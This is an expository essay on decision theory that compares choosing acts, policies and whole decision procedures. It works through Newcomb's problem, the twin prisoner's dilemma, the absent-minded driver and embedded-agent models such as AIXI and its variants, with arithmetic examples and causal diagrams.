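# Choosing a decision procedure when mind and environment are correlated

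## Acts, policies and procedures: what is chosen at the top level

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its options will lead to. The agent may be a person, a company or a computer program. Most of the field deals with single choices, such as whether to carry a raincoat on a cloudy day. But an agent can also choose at a higher level, by picking the rule or algorithm that will make its single choices.

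If the world responded only to what the agent did, this higher choice would add very little, because an agent that chose well on each occasion would have almost nothing left to gain. The higher choice matters more when something in the world is also correlated with how the agent thinks. For example, another person may have predicted the agent's choice, or a copy of the agent may face the same choice elsewhere. Philosophers have argued about such cases since 1969, mostly as puzzles about single acts, so this section starts with the theory of single acts.

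### Expected utility

A utility is a number that measures how much an agent values an outcome. *On choosing how to choose* (Pettigrew, 2023) describes a patient who has one of two illnesses and can take one of two medicines. The patient's present utility is 3, and the medicines would change it as follows.

| | Illness 1 | Illness 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine 1 | 9 | 3 |
| Medicine 2 | 0 | 10 |

After listening to the doctor, the patient is 40% confident of having Illness 1 and 60% confident of having Illness 2. The expected utility of a medicine is the average of its possible utilities, each weighted by its probability. This is 0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 3 = 5.4 for Medicine 1 and 0.4 × 0 + 0.6 × 10 = 6 for Medicine 2. So the patient should take Medicine 2, even though it is the only option that could make things worse.

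The sum is easy here because taking a medicine has no bearing on which illness the patient already has. In many other choices, the act does have a bearing on the state of the world. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* describes a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, and so doesn't study. He ignores that studying makes passing more likely. The weight on each state has to be its probability *if* the agent performs the act, and the two main theories of rational choice differ on how to read that "if".

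In evidential decision theory (EDT), it is an ordinary conditional probability, P(S | A), the probability of the state S given that the agent does A. The best act is then the one that would be the best news. Causal decision theory (CDT) counts only the act's expected effects. Evidence and influence usually go together (studying helps cause a pass and is also a sign of one), but one event can be evidence for another without affecting it. If a coin of unknown bias lands heads, that is some evidence that it will land heads next time, though one toss has no effect on another.

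David Lewis gave CDT one of its standard formulations. The agent lists every hypothesis K about how the things it cares about depend causally on its present acts. To evaluate an act, it works out how good the act would be if each hypothesis were true, then adds up these values, weighting each by the hypothesis's current probability. In symbols, EU(A) = Σ P(K) × U(K & A). P(K) is the same for every act, whereas in EDT the probability of a hypothesis may vary with the act being considered.

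### Newcomb's problem

Robert Nozick published the best-known case of conflict between the theories in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb. A clear box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. An agent may take the opaque box alone or take both. The agent knows all this, and also knows that a reliable predictor has already put the million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has left the box empty if it predicted that the agent would take both.

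| | Predictor foresaw one box | Predictor foresaw two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Under CDT, the agent treats the prediction as a past event it cannot change. Let q be the agent's probability that the predictor predicted it would take one box, and let utility equal dollars. Taking one box is worth 1,000,000q, and taking both is worth 1,000,000q + 1,000. Taking both is therefore worth $1,000 more, whatever q is.

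Under EDT, the agent's choice is evidence about the prediction. Suppose the predictor is right 90% of the time about either kind of chooser. Taking one box then has an expected value of 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000, and taking both has an expected value of 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. With these prizes, one-boxing has the higher expected value whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%.

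Applying CDT correctly depends on choosing states that the agent's act cannot influence. "The prediction is right" and "the prediction is wrong" fail this test because, once the predictor has made its prediction, the agent's act settles whether it was right. Someone who used these as the columns and gave "right" a fixed probability of 90% for both acts would get $900,000 against $101,000 again, and might wrongly conclude that CDT favours one box. Lewis's formula avoids this error by allowing only his causal hypotheses as states.

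Both camps agree that one-boxers end up richer, and people who favour one box cite this in its defence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, causal decision theorists usually reply that the problem is an unusual case where the predictor rewards irrationality, and that a one-boxer who gets $1 million would have had $1,000 more by taking both boxes. Some maintain this even if the predictor is certain to be right.

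### The prisoner's dilemma against a near-copy

Two prisoners who cannot communicate must each cooperate or defect. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) uses a version in which the players are identical deterministic programs and each knows this. The first number in each cell is the row player's payoff.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
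| Defect | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Under CDT, the agent reasons as it did about the boxes. It assigns probability p to the other program cooperating and holds p fixed, because its own act has no causal effect on that program. Its expected payoff is 2p from cooperating and 2p + 1 from defecting, so it should defect. Under EDT, the agent notices that the two programs will act alike, so it expects 2 if it cooperates and 1 if it defects.

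Cooperating can have the higher evidential value even if the other player is not an exact copy. Suppose the other player makes the same choice as the agent 90% of the time, whichever choice that is. The evidential value of cooperating is then 0.9 × 2 = 1.8, against 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 3 = 1.2 for defecting, and cooperating stays ahead as long as the probability of a match is above 75%. A weaker correlation can be enough when the agent gives up less relative to what is at stake. In Newcomb's problem the agent gives up $1,000 with $1 million at stake, so the threshold is only 50.05%. Here, cooperating lowers the agent's payoff by 1, and the other player's cooperation raises it by only 2.

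Soares and Fallenstein believe that the agent should cooperate, also at 90%, but they reject EDT because they think it favours acts that are merely signs of good outcomes. They argue for cooperation on the grounds that the two programs are logically connected, since both run the same computation and one cannot cooperate while the other defects. Functional and updateless decision theory both take such connections into account. Many decision theorists disagree and hold that an agent should defect even against a perfect copy of itself.

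### Four objects of choice

So far the agent has been choosing an *act*, which is what it does in one situation. It might instead choose a *policy*, which maps each observation it might make to an act. Suppose the patient could have a blood test before treatment, and the result could be positive or negative. With two medicines and two results, there are four policies, such as "Medicine 1 if positive, Medicine 2 if negative". In general, k acts and n possible observations give kⁿ policies. A policy specifies an act even for results that don't occur. If the agent and environment affected each other only through observations and acts, an assumption known as the Cartesian boundary, the agent's policy would be the only thing about it that could affect how well it did.

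A *disposition* is a standing tendency to act in a certain way when the occasion arises. An agent has it before the occasion and may have picked it up through habit or upbringing, without calculation. Newcomb's problem shows why the term is needed. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, a causal decision theorist can agree that a rational person would prepare for the problem by cultivating a disposition to take one box. The disposition prompts the favourable prediction and later produces the act. On the causal view, all the benefit comes through the prediction, and the act itself only forfeits $1,000.

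A *decision procedure* is a rule or algorithm that takes a decision problem, together with the agent's beliefs and desires, and returns an act. Pettigrew defines a decision theory in nearly the same way, as a function that takes a decision problem and, where relevant, the agent's attitudes, such as its degrees of belief or its attitude to risk. The function returns the set of options that are rationally permissible for an agent with those attitudes. That set may have several members, so a theory needs some way of breaking ties before it is a procedure. Pettigrew provides one by including, in his description of the world, a proposition about which option the agent would take in a tie.

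Procedures are more general than policies. The patient's policy is a table for one problem, while a procedure can produce such a table for any problem, and the table can change with the inputs. If the patient had thought the two illnesses equally likely, Medicine 1 would have been worth 6 and Medicine 2 only 5, so the same procedure would have selected Medicine 1. One cannot infer an agent's procedure from a few of its acts. CDT and EDT both lead the patient to Medicine 2, because neither medicine causes or indicates either illness. Someone who saw only medical decisions like this one might never learn which theory the patient used.

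In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill argues that any theory of what is good or right should specify which kind of object it assesses and whether it does so directly or indirectly. His example is Brad Hooker's ethical theory, rule-consequentialism. It assesses sets of rules by their consequences but assesses an act by whether it conforms to the best set, so the right act may not have the best consequences. Decision theory could have the same structure. One could judge procedures by how well agents fare with them, then judge each act by whether the best procedure would select it. Alternatively, one could judge each act by its own expected utility and treat procedures as tools for choosing acts.

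### Choosing among procedures

A choice is top-level when its options are procedures. Pettigrew describes a simple form, which he calls a meta decision problem. Its options are decision theories. Each state of the world specifies which ordinary problem the agent will face, what the facts are in that problem, and how the agent would break a tie. A theory's utility in a state is the utility of the option it leads the agent to take there.

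In the patient's problem, Maximin, the rule of picking the option whose worst outcome is best, selects Medicine 1, whose worst result is 3. Expected utility theory selects Medicine 2. If the patient has Illness 1, using Maximin yields 9 and using expected utility theory yields 0. If the patient has Illness 2, the figures are 3 and 10. By the patient's own probabilities, using Maximin has an expected utility of 5.4 and using expected utility theory has one of 6, the same as the two medicines. Evaluating procedures instead of medicines changes nothing here, because the illness is the same whatever procedure the patient uses. Pettigrew confines his analysis to problems in which the states are independent of the options, and he leaves the causal and evidential versions of expected utility for later work.

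In a fuller top-level choice, the agent expects to face many problems, including some it cannot foresee, and the outcome of picking a procedure is the whole course of its life under that procedure. Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, works at roughly this scale. He takes the agent's aim to be that its life go as well as possible, and he compares whole courses of action instead of asking at each moment which act would be best from then on. The aim need not be selfish, since Gauthier allows that it could be for the world to go as well as possible from the agent's own point of view.

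An agent cannot compare decision procedures from a neutral standpoint. To rank them as means to an end, it needs an account of how to choose between means, which is what a decision theory is supposed to provide. So it has to evaluate the candidates with a procedure it already uses, which may or may not be the one it selects. Two agents with the same beliefs and desires could consider the same candidates and choose differently because one began with CDT and the other with EDT.

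Adopting a decision procedure can be a single act with long effects, so it seems to me that an agent could choose one even if the principle of maximising utility applies only to options that the agent can adopt at will and at once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out this common view of options. Nobody can carry out a lifetime of decisions at once, so on this view each choice in a series should be assessed when it arises. A programmer who writes a decision algorithm controls it about as directly as anyone controls anything, but a person who would like to become a reliable one-boxer has less control and may have only resolutions and practice to work with.

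### Choosing a procedure and believing a theory

Choosing a procedure is also different from judging that it states the truth about which acts are rational. MacAskill illustrates the difference with chess. Checkmate is the standard for who has won, but a player who thought only about checkmate would play worse than one who followed rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out early. Similarly, a person may accept CDT as the correct standard for acts and still have good causal reasons to adopt some other procedure. For example, a causal decision theorist who cultivates a disposition to one-box sees no contradiction in calling it rational to cultivate the disposition and irrational to one-box.

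Pettigrew thinks the answers to the two questions cannot diverge this much, at least for an ideal agent that can always work out what its theory implies. He argues that if a theory is right about which options are permissible, it could hardly be impermissible to use it. This is persuasive when the only effect of using a theory is that the agent takes the options it permits. But in Newcomb's problem the predictor also responds to what kind of chooser the agent is, so an agent might be right about every act and end up with less money as a result.

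Others have tried to close the gap from the opposite direction, judging acts by the dispositions they express. MacIntosh's *Preference's Progress* attributes to Gauthier, on one reading, the view that a choice is rational if it expresses a disposition whose adoption maximises the agent's expected utility. Parfit (2001), in *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality*, replies with a case of two people on a desert island who can each tell what the other is disposed to do. One regularly threatens to set off a bomb to enslave the other, who sensibly becomes disposed to ignore threats. Then, in a momentary lapse, the bomber threatens to blow them both up over a coconut. If acts were rational whenever they expressed a rational disposition, it would be rational to ignore this threat too, even knowing that doing so means death. Gauthier once accepted that conclusion but later revised his view.

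Evaluating acts and evaluating procedures might favour different choices, because a procedure can have effects, or correlates, that no single act of the agent has. In Gauthier's example, two farmers would both gain by helping each other with the harvest, but one of them needs help first and is about to retire to Florida. Once he has been helped, returning the favour would take effort and bring him no benefit. His neighbour can see that he reasons this way and doesn't help him, so both harvest alone. Soares and Fallenstein find a similar difference in the case of the copied program. If a programmer can edit one copy after the copying and before the game, CDT correctly implies that she should make it defect, since the edit doesn't change the other copy. But if she is writing the algorithm that both copies will run, she should write one that cooperates.

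## Does the environment depend on the mind except through acts?

If the programmer of the two copies were writing for only one agent, and nobody else could inspect its code, her best program would pick the best act on every occasion. An agent facing a top-level choice can therefore start by asking whether its environment depends on how it thinks other than through its acts. If it doesn't, and a few other assumptions hold, choosing a procedure has no benefit beyond choosing good acts.

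### The Cartesian boundary

Only observations and acts are supposed to cross the boundary between an agent and its environment. In *Cartesian agent-environment boundary*, Yudkowsky gives two examples of events that violate this. An agent might eat a psychedelic mushroom that alters the computations it thinks with, or drop an anvil on its own head. In both cases the environment changes the mind by a route other than observation. The other direction matters more when an agent is choosing a procedure, because through influence or correlation the environment can depend on the mind itself and not only on the acts.

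This part of the boundary has a simple formal statement. Let h be the history of acts and observations up to some moment, a the agent's next act, e the observation that follows, and D the decision procedure that produced the acts. The boundary holds if

P(e | h, a, D) = P(e | h, a)

for every history and act, and for every procedure that could have produced them. Someone who knows what the agent has done and seen can't predict the next observation any better by learning how the agent decides.

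In chess against a stranger, the environment depends on the mind only through acts, since the stranger's reply depends on the moves and not on the thinking behind them. This isn't true in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the predictor studies the agent's program. One program is written to take only the opaque box. Another is written to take both boxes, and its robot arm jams before it reaches the clear one. Both end up taking only the opaque box, but the first will probably find $1 million in it and the second will probably find nothing.

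*Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) writes an environment as a function ν(e₁…eₜ ‖ a₁…aₜ), which gives the probability of a series of observations and rewards given the agent's series of acts. The agent's procedure doesn't appear in this function. Arbital's *Cartesian agent* describes the usual way to build such a model, in which the agent and the environment are separate Turing machines (abstract computers) that each receive the other's output.

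### One agent outside its world and one inside

*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) illustrates the boundary with two characters. Alexei is playing a video game. He sees only the screen and acts only through the controller, so he can treat the game as a function from button presses to pixels and look for the presses that score best. He doesn't need to think about his own brain, because it isn't in the game. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to improve. She is made of the same material as everything around her, she is too small to hold a full model of her world, and that world may contain other things that reason as she does. Her choice is itself a fact about the world. Since she will take only one act, it isn't clear what it means for her to compare it with the others.

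There is a well-developed mathematical theory for agents like Alexei. Marcus Hutter's AIXI, an idealised agent, gives some probability to every computable environment, with more for simpler ones, and chooses acts that maximise its expected total reward. Demski and Garrabrant say there is no comparable theory for agents like Emmy.

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, express a similar contrast as two models. In their *dualistic* model, each act comes with fixed probabilities for what follows it, and the agent takes the act with the highest expected utility. Their *physicalistic* model adds a hidden state s, which contains information about the agent that the agent itself lacks. For a single choice, the probabilities factor as

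P(s, a, e) = P(s) × P(a | s) × P(e | s, a).

The middle factor, the probability that the agent will take act a if the hidden state is s, has no counterpart in the dualistic model. In Newcomb's problem, the hidden state is the content of the opaque box. Suppose this box is equally likely to be full or empty, and that the agent takes only this box 90% of the time when it is full and takes both boxes 90% of the time when it is empty. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the opaque box is full, given that the agent takes only that box, is also 90%. EDT uses this figure to evaluate one-boxing, while CDT uses the unconditional 50%.

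If only one hidden state were possible, no act could be evidence about it, and this difference between the theories would disappear. Everitt and colleagues think real cases often have the structure of Newcomb's problem. For example, an employer judges whether an employee is trustworthy, and a parent guesses what a child intends. AI researchers may have relied so much on dualistic models because these models suit chess, Go and video games.

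### Why good acts are enough inside the boundary

The earlier patient example illustrates the result. As before, Illness 1 has a probability of 40%. Medicine 1 is worth 9 against Illness 1 and 3 against Illness 2, while Medicine 2 is worth 0 against Illness 1 and 10 against Illness 2. Now suppose the patient can first have a blood test, which subtracts 1 from the value of the outcome. The result is positive half the time. A positive result raises the probability of Illness 1 to 70%, and a negative result lowers it to 10%.

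Backward induction solves the problem by starting from the last choice. After a positive result, Medicine 1 is worth 0.7 × 9 + 0.3 × 3 = 7.2 and Medicine 2 is worth 3. After a negative result, Medicine 1 is worth 3.6 and Medicine 2 is worth 9. The patient will therefore take Medicine 1 after a positive result and Medicine 2 after a negative one, so having the test is worth 0.5 × 7.2 + 0.5 × 9 − 1 = 7.1. Without the test, the best option is Medicine 2, which is worth 6, so the patient should have the test.

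The patient could instead compare whole policies. Leaving aside what a policy prescribes for situations it never reaches, there are six.

| Policy | Expected utility |
|---|---|
| No test, Medicine 1 | 5.4 |
| No test, Medicine 2 | 6.0 |
| Test, then Medicine 1 either way | 4.4 |
| Test, then Medicine 2 either way | 5.0 |
| Test, then Medicine 1 if positive, Medicine 2 if negative | 7.1 |
| Test, then Medicine 2 if positive, Medicine 1 if negative | 2.3 |

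Backward induction found the best policy because the patient can maximise each branch separately and add up the results. A policy's expected utility is a sum with one term for each way events could go. Inside the boundary, the probability in each term depends only on the acts and observations in that course of events, so changing what the patient would do after a positive result doesn't affect any term with a negative result. Wyeth and Hutter therefore write the best policy both as a single maximisation over whole policies and as a chain that alternates between maximising over acts and averaging over what the agent might observe.

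The environment can be arbitrarily complex. In *Self-Optimizing and Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures*, for instance, it may respond to the agent's entire history of actions. The result still allows some procedures to be better than others. A patient who would otherwise use Maximin may gain by switching to expected utility, but only because the switch leads to better acts, and no procedure can do better than 7.1.

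Suppose that the maker of Medicine 2 interviews patients who have had the test and predicts perfectly how they would use the result. Before the result arrives, it gives a gift worth 5 to anyone who would take Medicine 2 whatever the result. That policy is now worth 10, and the rest of the table stays the same. Backward induction still favours Medicine 1 after a positive result, by 7.2 to 3, because by then the patient either already has the gift or doesn't. A patient who reasons this way gets 7.1. The branches are no longer separate, because what the patient would do after a positive result now affects the payoff after a negative one.

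Planning the whole policy in advance may not remove the problem. Everitt and colleagues prove that, for a causal agent, intervening on all its future acts at once gives the same probabilities for the next observation as intervening on the next act alone. The plan affects a prediction only if one of its acts can cause the prediction. In their example, an agent about to face Newcomb's problem can pay $300,000 for a contract that will fine it $2,000 if it takes both boxes. A causal agent signs if the prediction has not yet been made. With a nearly perfect predictor, it can then expect to end up with about $700,000 instead of $1,000. An evidential agent would take one box anyway, so it doesn't need the contract.

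An evidential agent's choice can depend on whether it treats only its next act or its whole future policy as evidence. Everitt and colleagues show this with a parasite that makes people want to pet cats. The agent can pay a doctor to test for the parasite and remove it. It does so if it treats only its next act as evidence, but if it treats its whole policy as evidence, it skips the doctor because its plan not to pet any kitten it meets already suggests that it doesn't have the parasite.

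### Other assumptions behind the result

An agent might care about procedures for their own sake. The patient might prefer following a doctor's advice to doing a calculation, even if both led to the same medicine. A bonus of 2 for deferring to a doctor who recommended Medicine 2 without a test would raise that option from 6 to 8, and the procedure would be worth choosing even though the resulting act is inferior. One could attribute this preference to an unusual utility function, but the utility would then depend on how the patient decided, and the sum would no longer divide into branches that contain only acts and observations.

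Thinking also takes time and energy. If working out the table delayed treatment and lowered the payoff by 2, a patient who did the calculation would get 5.1, while one who took Medicine 2 by habit would get 6. Here a crude procedure does better than a careful one even though nobody is predicting anything. The result assumes that calculating doesn't lower the payoff, or at least that it lowers it by the same amount under every candidate procedure.

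The agent's aims also have to stay the same over time. Everitt and colleagues point out that an agent that always cares about a fixed number of steps ahead can make a plan and later abandon it, because the later self counts rewards that the earlier self ignored. They avoid this by giving the agent a fixed lifetime and having it care about all rewards up to the end. Without some such condition, a present self could gain by binding its later selves to a procedure, even in a perfectly Cartesian world.

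Finally, the agent needs *perfect recall*, which means that whenever it can't tell two situations apart, it has seen the same things and made the same choices on the way to both. An agent without it may have to use the same rule in several situations, so what it does in one can be evidence of what it does in another.

### The absent-minded driver

*On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) gives the standard example. A driver in a bar plans his journey home. The motorway has two exits. The first leads to a disastrous area and is worth 0, and the second leads home and is worth 4. If he passes both, he spends the night at a motel, which is worth 1. When he reaches an exit, he can't tell which one it is and can't remember whether he has already passed one.

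If the driver can't randomise, he has two possible plans. Always leaving the motorway gets him 0 and always continuing gets him 1, so he plans to continue. But when he reaches an exit, he reasons that it is equally likely to be the first or the second, so leaving now seems to be worth 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 4 = 2. He now wants to drop his plan, even though he has learned only what he expected to learn and his preferences haven't changed.

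Randomising helps him but doesn't immediately settle what he should do. If he continues with probability p at each exit, his expected payoff is 4p(1 − p) + p², which peaks at 4/3 when p = 2/3. Under this plan he reaches the second exit two-thirds as often as the first, so on arriving at an exit he should be 60% confident that it is the first. If he recalculates the best p from that point onwards, he gets 1/3. But a driver who continued with probability 1/3 at both exits would average only 1.

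The recalculation treats the new p as a rule that will also govern any later exit. Suppose instead that the driver chooses only for the exit in front of him and assumes that he continues with probability 2/3 at the other one. Leaving is worth 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 2 if this is the first exit and 1 if it is the second, which averages 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. The options are equally good, so he has no reason to change his plan. Piccione and Rubinstein obtain this kind of consistency by treating the driver at different moments as separate selves. Aumann, Hart and Perry, in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, hold that there is no paradox and that planning and acting merely involve different considerations.

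Even if they are right, choosing acts separately doesn't always find the best rule. For example, suppose a driver passes two identical junctions and gets 3 for turning left at both, 1 for turning right at both, and 0 otherwise. If he expects to turn right at the other junction, turning right here is his best act, so he can be stuck with 1 indefinitely. He gets 3 if he chooses a rule for both junctions. Arbital's *Absent-Minded Driver dilemma* classes the original case with Newcomb's problem on similar grounds, because the driver's two decisions are correlated purely through his poor memory.

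A driver with this problem is much like an organisation whose members share its goals but can't communicate. Piccione and Rubinstein mention this interpretation, which goes back to Isbell in 1957. Head office issues one set of instructions, and each member follows them without knowing what the others have already done. Choosing the instructions is a top-level choice, and it can be valuable even if nobody outside the organisation has read them.

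### How the boundary fails

The environment can depend on the mind other than through acts, perhaps most obviously when someone reads or predicts the agent's mind. Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, in *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments*, study this by extending the Markov decision process, the standard model in which the next state and reward depend on the present state and the act. In their version, both can also depend directly on the agent's policy. In their model of Newcomb's problem, if the policy one-boxes with probability p, then one-boxing yields a reward of 10 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Two-boxing always yields 5 more.

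Under a policy that takes one box with probability p, one-boxing is worth 10p on average and two-boxing is worth 10p + 5, so two-boxing is better by 5 whatever p is. But the policy as a whole is worth p × 10p + (1 − p)(10p + 5) = 5 + 5p, which is highest when the agent always takes one box. Bell and colleagues show that a learning program cannot settle on this policy if it estimates the value of each act, keeps trying both, and increasingly picks the one with the higher estimate. *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) takes their result as a reason to evaluate policies more directly, and implements an agent for small Newcomb-like problems that plans using a lower bound on expected reward.

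Something that can read the agent's mind can also predict what the agent would do in situations that never arise. *Extending Environments To Measure Self-Reflection In Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes test environments that contain an untrained copy of the agent. One trains the copy on the real agent's history with every reward set to 0, to find out how the agent would have behaved if it had never been rewarded. A record of the agent's actual acts might not contain this information. The predictions don't have to be perfect. Soares and Fallenstein point out that an artificial agent could find itself in a prisoner's dilemma with its own programmers, who know its workings well enough to predict it 90% of the time.

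Copies of the agent produce the same sort of dependence without predicting anything. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (2024) uses the term *dependants* for parts of the environment whose policies are functions of the agent's policy. If the agent follows policy π, dependant j follows Fⱼ(π). If Fⱼ returns π, the dependant is in effect a copy of the agent. Other functions can represent less exact imitators, or a rival who does the opposite.

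A common cause can also shape both the mind and the world. In the parasite case, infection makes a person more likely to pet the kitten and causes unpleasant symptoms, but the petting itself is harmless. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, give the examples of artificial agents built from the same base model and organisms that share genes. They add that agents can also resemble each other without a shared origin if they arrive at similar solutions to similar tasks. How each of these links reaches the mind matters a great deal, and causal diagrams help to trace it.

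Finally, thinking is a physical process with physical effects. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that may overheat if it computes too much. Two procedures could then choose the same act but leave the agent in different conditions. They also describe a real experiment by Bird and Layzell, in which a genetic algorithm was meant to evolve an oscillating circuit but instead used the tracks on its motherboard as a makeshift radio to amplify signals from nearby computers. The system interacted with its surroundings through a channel its designers had not counted as an output.

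### Redrawing the boundary

Describing the situation differently can sometimes restore the condition. Heat is a fairly easy case if the agent counts "keep calculating for another minute" as one of its acts. The heat is then an ordinary consequence of that act, and the agent can weigh it against the value of a better answer. But deciding whether to keep calculating also takes some calculation, which the new description leaves out. Soares and Fallenstein think a causal model could plausibly handle overheating, though they say it isn't yet obvious how to build one.

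Reputation, too, often depends on the mind only through acts, if one looks at a long enough history. Bell and colleagues describe self-driving cars so careful that other drivers bully them by cutting in. If the drivers learned this by watching earlier trips, and one treats the whole fleet as a single agent, they are responding to that agent's past acts. If one instead treats a new car as its own agent, it inherits a reputation it did nothing to earn. And if the drivers learned about the cars by reading how they work, they aren't responding to past acts, however much history one includes.

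If two programs are exact copies and must make the same choice, one could draw a larger boundary and treat them as a single agent that acts in two places. The prisoner's dilemma then has only two possible outcomes, mutual cooperation and mutual defection. Decision theorists disagree partly over whether this is legitimate. Demski and Garrabrant observe that whether Emmy seems to control one copy or both depends on where one draws the boundary around "yourself". They suggest that control over merely similar agents should fall off sharply as the correlation weakens, but they don't know how to make this precise. The larger boundary must either include or exclude such an agent, and neither is accurate.

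A problem involving prediction is easiest to model as an ordinary decision problem when only the act matters. Bell and colleagues note that a Markov decision process can represent Newcomb's problem if the predictor guesses the act itself with fixed accuracy and the agent can't randomise unpredictably. The model assigns one-boxing a 90% chance of $1 million. Everitt and colleagues describe how to do the same in their own model, by merging all the hidden states into one and treating uncertainty about the box as randomness that follows the act. This leaves evidential values unchanged but can change what a causal agent does. A causal decision theorist would object that the new model treats one-boxing as a cause of the money when it is only a sign of it, so using the model already takes a side in the dispute over Newcomb's problem. Everitt and colleagues say there is no general principle for deciding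 what belongs in the hidden state.

A more general method is to treat the selection of a policy as the agent's only act. If the world responds to the policy and to nothing else about the mind, its response then depends only on that act. This works for the patient and the drug maker if the patient selects the policy before the interview, but the patient is then already making something close to a top-level choice. The method fails if the world responds to the process behind the policy, as in the overheating case, because two procedures with identical policies may have different results.

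Demski and Garrabrant raise another difficulty. People who discuss decision problems usually stand outside them, describe the world apart from the agent, and ask which agent would do best there. By then they have already separated the agent from everything else, which is most of what solving the problem requires. An agent inside the problem has to make that separation itself, and it may not be able to observe how the rest of the world depends on it.

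### Agents that model themselves as part of the world

Orseau and Ring (2012), in *Space Time Embedded Intelligence*, try to remove AIXI's assumption of a boundary between agent and environment. They start from the standard formula, which separates policy from environment, and develop versions in which the agent is increasingly part of its surroundings. In the most extreme version, as Wyeth and Hutter describe it, the agent is just a collection of bits on the tape of the machine that computes the universe. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that a theory with so few assumptions is useful. Demski and Garrabrant object that the theory relies on a designer who selects the agent from outside the universe, which an embedded agent can't do.

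Wyeth and Hutter make a smaller change to AIXI, which treats its acts as inputs to an unknown environment. Their variant, joint AIXI, treats acts and observations as one sequence and looks for rules that could have generated all of it. Each hypothesis is weighted partly by how well it predicted the agent's own acts, so an act becomes evidence about the world, much as in EDT. They also show that acts carry no such evidence if the agent's prior for each combination of policy and environment is the product of a prior for the policy and one for the environment. The model of the environment then matches AIXI's up to a constant factor. An agent with this kind of prior has assumed the boundary between itself and its environment before making any observations.

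Giving up that assumption makes learning harder. In one simple environment, each reward is 0 or 1 and repeats the agent's last act. Wyeth and Hutter prove that for some sequences of acts, joint AIXI's predictions never converge on this rule. If the probabilities are rescaled so that they always add up to 1, the predictor learns every deterministic environment in the class they consider. An adversary might select the sequences that prevent convergence, but nobody knows whether joint AIXI would ever choose them itself.

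Meulemans and colleagues go further and give agents beliefs about whole universes. Each hypothesis describes the agent together with its surroundings, and the agent predicts its own acts as well as its observations. The true universe must be among the hypotheses, which is difficult to arrange because AIXI is not computable and so lies outside the class of environments it considers. Meulemans and colleagues solve this with a *reflective oracle*, an idealised device that can answer questions about machines that use the same device.

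Meulemans and colleagues prove that if such an agent starts with a prior that favours simple universes, its beliefs always include some statistical dependence between its own policy and its environment. A universe with several similar agents takes less code to describe than one in which every agent is different, so it gets a higher prior probability. In the prisoner's dilemma against a twin, these agents can treat their own cooperation as evidence that the twin will cooperate. If the agents interact for long enough, their behaviour approaches what the researchers call a *subjective embedded equilibrium*, in which each agent does nearly as well as possible by its own beliefs, including beliefs about how its acts correlate with those of others.

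These theorems are about idealised agents with unlimited computing power. Also, a nonzero dependence can be too small to matter, as in the earlier prisoner's dilemma when the probability of a match is below 75%. So even an agent that is sure the boundary fails somewhere needs to know how strong the correlation is and which of its possible choices the correlation would follow.

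## Finding which part of the mind the environment tracks

A correlation between an agent and its environment can start at many points in the agent's mind. A predictor might look at the agent's genes, habits, program, or last thought before acting. Two predictors can be equally accurate but respond to different things, so the agent can't tell from the strength of the correlation whether it can influence the prediction. Choosing a procedure changes a prediction only if the predictor responds to the procedure itself or to something the procedure affects. A causal diagram makes this fairly easy to check.

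### Drawing the diagram

A causal diagram has a node for each thing that could turn out in more than one way, and arrows from each node to whatever it directly influences. For example, low air pressure makes a barometer fall and also brings storms:

barometer ← air pressure → storm

The barometer is good evidence about the storm even though no arrow connects them. Moving the needle by hand is an *intervention*, and it doesn't affect the storm. In the diagram, the intervention removes the arrow from the pressure to the barometer, because the pressure no longer determines the reading. Nothing then links the barometer to the storm.

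Knowing the air pressure also removes the correlation. A forecaster who has an exact figure for the pressure learns nothing more about the storm from the barometer, so the pressure *screens off* the barometer from the storm. The middle node of a causal chain screens off the two ends in the same way. If a virus causes headaches only by causing a fever, then a doctor who knows that a patient has the fever can't predict the headache any better by learning about the virus. But a shared effect doesn't make its causes correlated. In Newcomb's problem, the act and the prediction both influence the payoff, and this gives no reason to expect the act to match the prediction.

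An agent can draw a diagram for a decision by starting from the payoff and working backwards, asking what each node depends on. In Newcomb's problem, the payoff depends on the act and on the contents of the opaque box. The contents depend on the prediction, and the prediction depends on whatever the predictor examined. The standard story describes a reliable predictor without explaining what it examined or how it works, and philosophers who fill in these details differently can reach opposite conclusions about what to do.

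### Eells's common cause

The act can't cause the prediction, which came earlier, and the story gives the prediction no influence over the act. According to a principle of Hans Reichenbach's, things that are correlated without influencing each other must have a common cause. Eells, in *Rational Decision and Causality*, uses this idea to defend EDT. He agrees with causal decision theorists that one should take both boxes, but he thinks that an evidential agent who knows its own mind will do so too. His diagram looks like this:

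prediction ← unknown cause → intention → act

Eells assumes only that the unknown cause, whatever it is, influences a rational person's act through that person's beliefs and desires (Huttegger 2023, *Reconciling Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*). An agent that knows its beliefs and desires therefore already has whatever evidence the act could provide about the prediction. Philosophers call this knowledge a *metatickle*. The name comes from an imaginary tickle that a person would feel if and only if the box were full, so the act would provide no further evidence.

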